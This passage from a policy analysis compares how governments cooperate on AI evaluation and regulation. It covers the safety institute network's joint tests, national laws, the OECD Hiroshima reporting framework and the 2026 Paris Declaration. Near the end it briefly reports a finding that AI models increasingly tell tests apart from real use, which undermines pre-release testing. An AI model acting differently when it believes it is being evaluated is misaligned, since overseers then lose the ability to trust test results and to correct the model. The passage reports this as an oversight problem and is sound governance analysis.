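None of the exercises shows, or was meant to show, that AI became safer in any member country. In February 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether a model was unsafe or ready for release. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were already public when members tested them. In the language exercise, members named the two models but did not reveal which had scored worse, and in the agent exercise they hid the models' names. A company with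 a poor result therefore faced none of the publicity that the OECD uses against governments in its bribery reviews, though developers could still learn from the general findings.

Members have also not agreed how safe a model must be. If two governments ran the agent test in the same way and both found a pass rate of 46 percent, one might forbid the company to sell the agent until the rate improved, while the other did nothing. They would then protect the public differently despite having the same results. They could also agree to accept 46 percent, which would be convergence on a low standard.

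Comparable tests could still help governments reach a safer outcome later by supplying the hard-to-fake evidence that states need in an assurance problem. For this, institutes would have to test the models that matter before release and share the results with each other. To set a common minimum, the approach that worked best in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, governments would also have to decide which score is too low and what happens to a model that gets it.

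## National AI rules compared with what governments agreed to share

Countries' test methods can converge while their laws on what companies must do diverge. In late 2023, a year before the AI network first met, none of its future members legally required developers to test advanced general-purpose models. Six of them (Canada, the EU, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had just backed the voluntary Hiroshima Process code of conduct. The code encourages developers to test their models, let outsiders test them and share information about incidents. Since then, some members have passed laws, while others have kept to voluntary arrangements or repealed binding ones.

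### Duties on developers

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this group. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. The Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, but companies that sign the July 2025 voluntary code of practice promise to use them in most cases.

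South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations must assess and reduce risks, set up a system for responding to safety incidents and send the science ministry the results. The government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 is much less strict. It tells businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses and give advice, but contains no penalties.

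In October 2023 US President Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found that no federal law or regulation applied to systems such as language models.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework. An earlier draft had set 90 days, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing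 or preclearance. Separately, the American institute has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

American practice may be stricter than these texts suggest. Tanner and colleagues mention a government "hold" on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which made foreign governments worry about their access to American AI. State law is also stricter than federal law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

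The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by early 2026. It relies on agreements with companies, which first accepted government testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was before parliament in 2023 but lapsed when the session ended in January 2025, leaving Canada with the voluntary code for generative AI it had published in September 2023.

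The table gives the position in late 2023, then at the date in the first column. "Voluntary" means that developers had promised to do something or the government had asked them to. Some of these governments may have acted since.

| Member and later date | Duty to test | Duty to report incidents | Independent evaluation | Government access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, August 2026 | Voluntary → law | Voluntary → law | Voluntary → Commission can order it | None → law |
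| South Korea, January 2026 | None → law for the largest systems | None → must have a response system | None → encouraged | None → officials can demand documents and inspect |
| Japan, September 2025 | Voluntary → voluntary | Voluntary → voluntary | Voluntary → voluntary | None → officials can investigate, without penalties |
| United States (federal), June 2026 | Voluntary → voluntary | Voluntary → voluntary | Voluntary → voluntary | Test results by order → voluntary |
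| United Kingdom, early 2026 | Voluntary → voluntary | Voluntary → voluntary | Voluntary → voluntary | Voluntary → voluntary |
| Canada, October 2025 | Voluntary → voluntary | Voluntary → voluntary | Voluntary → voluntary | None → no legal right |

Rules on testing became stricter on average and less alike, measured on a rough scale of 0 for no arrangement, 1 for a voluntary one and 2 for a legal duty. The average across the six members rises from 0.83 to 1.33, and the standard deviation from 0.37 to 0.47. The conclusion is the same if California's law counts as American policy, which makes the later average 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5.

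The United States had the strictest rule on government access in late 2023 but has since relaxed it, and the EU and South Korea now have stricter rules. Australia, a network member not shown in the table, considered mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024 and then set them aside in its December 2025 national AI plan.

The score counts all laws equally, which hides differences in their content. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Signatories of the European code promise to file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

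All of this concerns written rules. Enforcement has barely begun, because the Commission could not fine model developers before August 2026 and South Korea is in its grace period. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that most risk management was still voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025.

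American rules may change again. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The bill could bring federal rules closer to Europe's, but California might lose its existing reporting duty.

### Where the changes came from

The main AI laws did not originate with the AI network, because work on them began before it first met. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators settled its rules for general-purpose models in December 2023. South Korea's parliament passed its law a month after the network's first meeting, but legislators had been working on AI bills for years. The American reversal followed a change of president.

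There is better evidence of influence from another exchange, the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. Tanner and colleagues record that California's incident-reporting rules draw on both it and a report by the state's own experts. Participants in their July 2026 dialogue also said that the international report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic harm) appear in Chinese AI law and guide work on tracking those risks. This is the participants' impression rather than a traced history, and the categories are broad enough that Chinese officials could have devised them independently. The report's influence on California is easier to establish, although the state's legislature might have required incident reports anyway.

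People may carry ideas between these texts. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the international report, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. A community of such experts could spread a view of competent practice without any government agreeing to it. A researcher would need successive drafts of the code to show that this happened.

Governments converged most clearly on setting up AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed within about a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments said they wanted these institutes to work together. A country without an institute had less to contribute to that work, so the exchange probably encouraged at least some governments to create one. The institutes can test models, but most cannot require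 developers to submit them.

### Why "safety" left the name

The AI network changed its name at the San Diego meeting in December 2025 to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable evaluation. Britain became coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same.

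Two leading members of the network had already dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Trump administration preferred to talk about innovation and security, so the name "safety institutes" no longer fit the network's American member.

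NIST, the American centre's parent agency, said in February 2026 that the centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The commerce secretary had told the centre to write guidelines for measuring and improving AI security and to help industry develop voluntary standards. These aims did not include preparing common legal duties.

The new name is weak evidence that members care less about danger, since their later guidance still covers finding a model's worst abilities. It describes more accurately what they can agree on. But the American aim of countering authoritarian influence makes China seem less likely to join, and either side may be less willing to accept a measurement method that serves the other's foreign policy.

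### Companies reporting on themselves

The Hiroshima process also has a reporting framework, run by the OECD, in which companies rather than governments do the reporting. The G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor use of the code of conduct, and the framework opened on 7 February 2025. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses advanced AI can answer a standard set of questions about how it manages risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them, and taking part does not certify that an organisation follows the code.

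By late November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The counts by country below come from its public list.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both 2025 and 2026. Amazon reported in 2025 and promised to do so again, but it was not on the 2026 list by late November. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, had also pledged a report but was not on the list either. Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories do not appear in either year, and no organisation on the list is British. Many participants, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school, do not build powerful models.

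Participation seems to depend on how much attention the host government gives the process. Japan started the process during its G7 presidency in 2023 and supplied the most reports in the first year. France supplied none that year, then supplied the most after holding the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosting the launch of a new version. Companies may report partly to please a government that has asked them to. That would be a real effect of the exchange, but weak evidence of how they manage risks.

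The OECD (2026) launched the new version of the reporting framework on 28 May, with more than 50 pledges to report. It is simpler for small companies, covers AI agents and has different questions for organisations that build models and those that use them. Reports sent by 1 September 2026 will feed into the next analysis, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. At least 15 of the first 25 organisations reported again in 2026. Repeat reports could eventually show whether a company's practices change, if the new questions are similar enough to the old ones.

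The evidence on what reporting has changed comes from the companies. According to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants felt the exercise helped them build internal capacity and coordinate their staff. Officials who filled in the OECD's anti-bribery questionnaire described a similar benefit. The companies' account is plausible because a company may never have had to set out its whole risk process in one place before. But the anti-bribery examiners then visit and question the answers, and nobody does that for the Hiroshima reports.

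The OECD's first analysis found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Without earlier reports or a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of this progress the companies would have made anyway. Governments seem only moderately interested in the results. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts from Évian in June 2026 did not mention the process, although the new version had appeared a few weeks earlier.

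### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, President Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on an AI safety and security declaration with three main parts.

Signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They recognised that the AI network could help make methods and results easier to compare. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold test tools and the results of risk assessments.

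The part on responsibility applies mainly to companies. Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could satisfy that wording by continuing to do what it already does, so the promise may have no depth in the sense used by Downs and colleagues.

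The part on incidents opens with a commitment to information sharing and early warning, but its operative sentence is weaker. In it, signatories "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments did commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns.

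The declaration names no deadline, reviewer or penalty. The versions published by the Élysée (*Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026) and the Dutch government include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it. This omission is unfortunate because states in an assurance problem need verification more than declarations.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. This is the longest published list, although the text remains open to new endorsements. It includes four of the AI network's ten members: Canada, France, Japan and the United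 Kingdom. The other six members, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU as an institution, are not listed.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and China did not, and that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part although his government did not sign. The text sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

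The declaration would add most in countries with few binding rules. The AI Act already applies in France, Finland and the Netherlands, and it is stricter on their developers than much of the declaration. Britain, Canada and Japan have no legal duty to publish test results, so a standard format would be a real change there. The findings are supposed to be public, so it will be clear within a year or two whether their governments follow the format.

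### Close partners and rival blocs

Smaller groups can share more. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership on AI safety science. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists regular exchanges on the abilities of advanced models, new risks and test methods. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and work on compatible security standards.

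There is no record of Canada running models in the network's joint exercises, so its staff could learn things from working beside British testers that they did not learn from marking answers. Sensitive reports will go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the two countries' intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Under Ding's model, a confidential route is better because a private warning is less likely to make rivals speed up. But outsiders can't see what the partners learned or whether they acted on it.

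Relations between the two countries with the most computing power for AI are moving the other way. All 193 UN members met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent working-level officials and emphasised adoption and economic growth. In late June it had gathered support in Washington for a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI, which 34 other governments signed.

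China held its own conference in Shanghai later in July, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. No Western governments and few African ones signed. Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe saw it as more of a display than a set of commitments, and worried that the American and Chinese initiatives together would divide AI governance into two camps. The Next Web (2026) reports that China is also working through the BRICS group of large emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

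The division could also extend to how AI models are tested. During the Geneva meetings, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their test tools. China is outside the AI network, so the initiative and the network could produce scores that nobody can compare. American testing is also partly closed to allies, because the June order calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities.

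The US and Chinese governments said in May that they would work together on AI safeguards, and Asia Times reported that the risks of advanced models would be high on the agenda when Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September. If both governments fear an accident more than they want a lead in AI, even a narrow exchange of information about incidents could be worth having, like the lists that India and Pakistan exchange.

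### Measurement before rules, or instead of them

The argument for starting with measurement is partly technical. A legal limit on what a model may do means little if developers can choose easier tests. Even the institutes' scores for the same model differed until they compared methods. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, so the law depends on someone writing good protocols. Faveri and colleagues, who studied earlier efforts to align rules in nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the internet, list early standards for definitions and measurement among the lessons.

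Governments that disagree about regulation can still compare test results, because this doesn't commit them to anything. The United States would probably not have stayed in a network that was drafting common legal duties. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed to harm. Better measurement reduces both risks.

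But only numerical limits require governments to agree first on how to measure danger. A government can require a developer to report incidents, admit outside testers or give officials access to a model without setting a limit on how dangerous the model may be. The EU and South Korea passed AI laws before anyone had agreed on test methods.

Singapore, Britain, the United States and Japan led the network's joint exercises, and none of them has a national law that requires developers to test advanced models. The EU and South Korea have such laws, but neither led an exercise. This pattern is the basis for the suspicion that measurement is replacing rules. With so few members, it may be chance. Governments that prefer voluntary arrangements may also invest in institutes because they have no regulator, in which case the testing is an addition rather than a replacement for a law.

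In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by 16 months, after the Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The duties on model developers stayed in place. Waiting for standards may be reasonable once, but testing methods for advanced models may never be finished. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable just as governments are learning to test in the same way.

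Governments can guard against indefinite delay by deciding in advance what happens if the standards are late. For example, a law could require developers to use the best available method from a set date and switch to the common one when it exists. Signatories of the Paris Declaration could do the same for the framework they promised, since the text does not prevent a government from making it compulsory at home.
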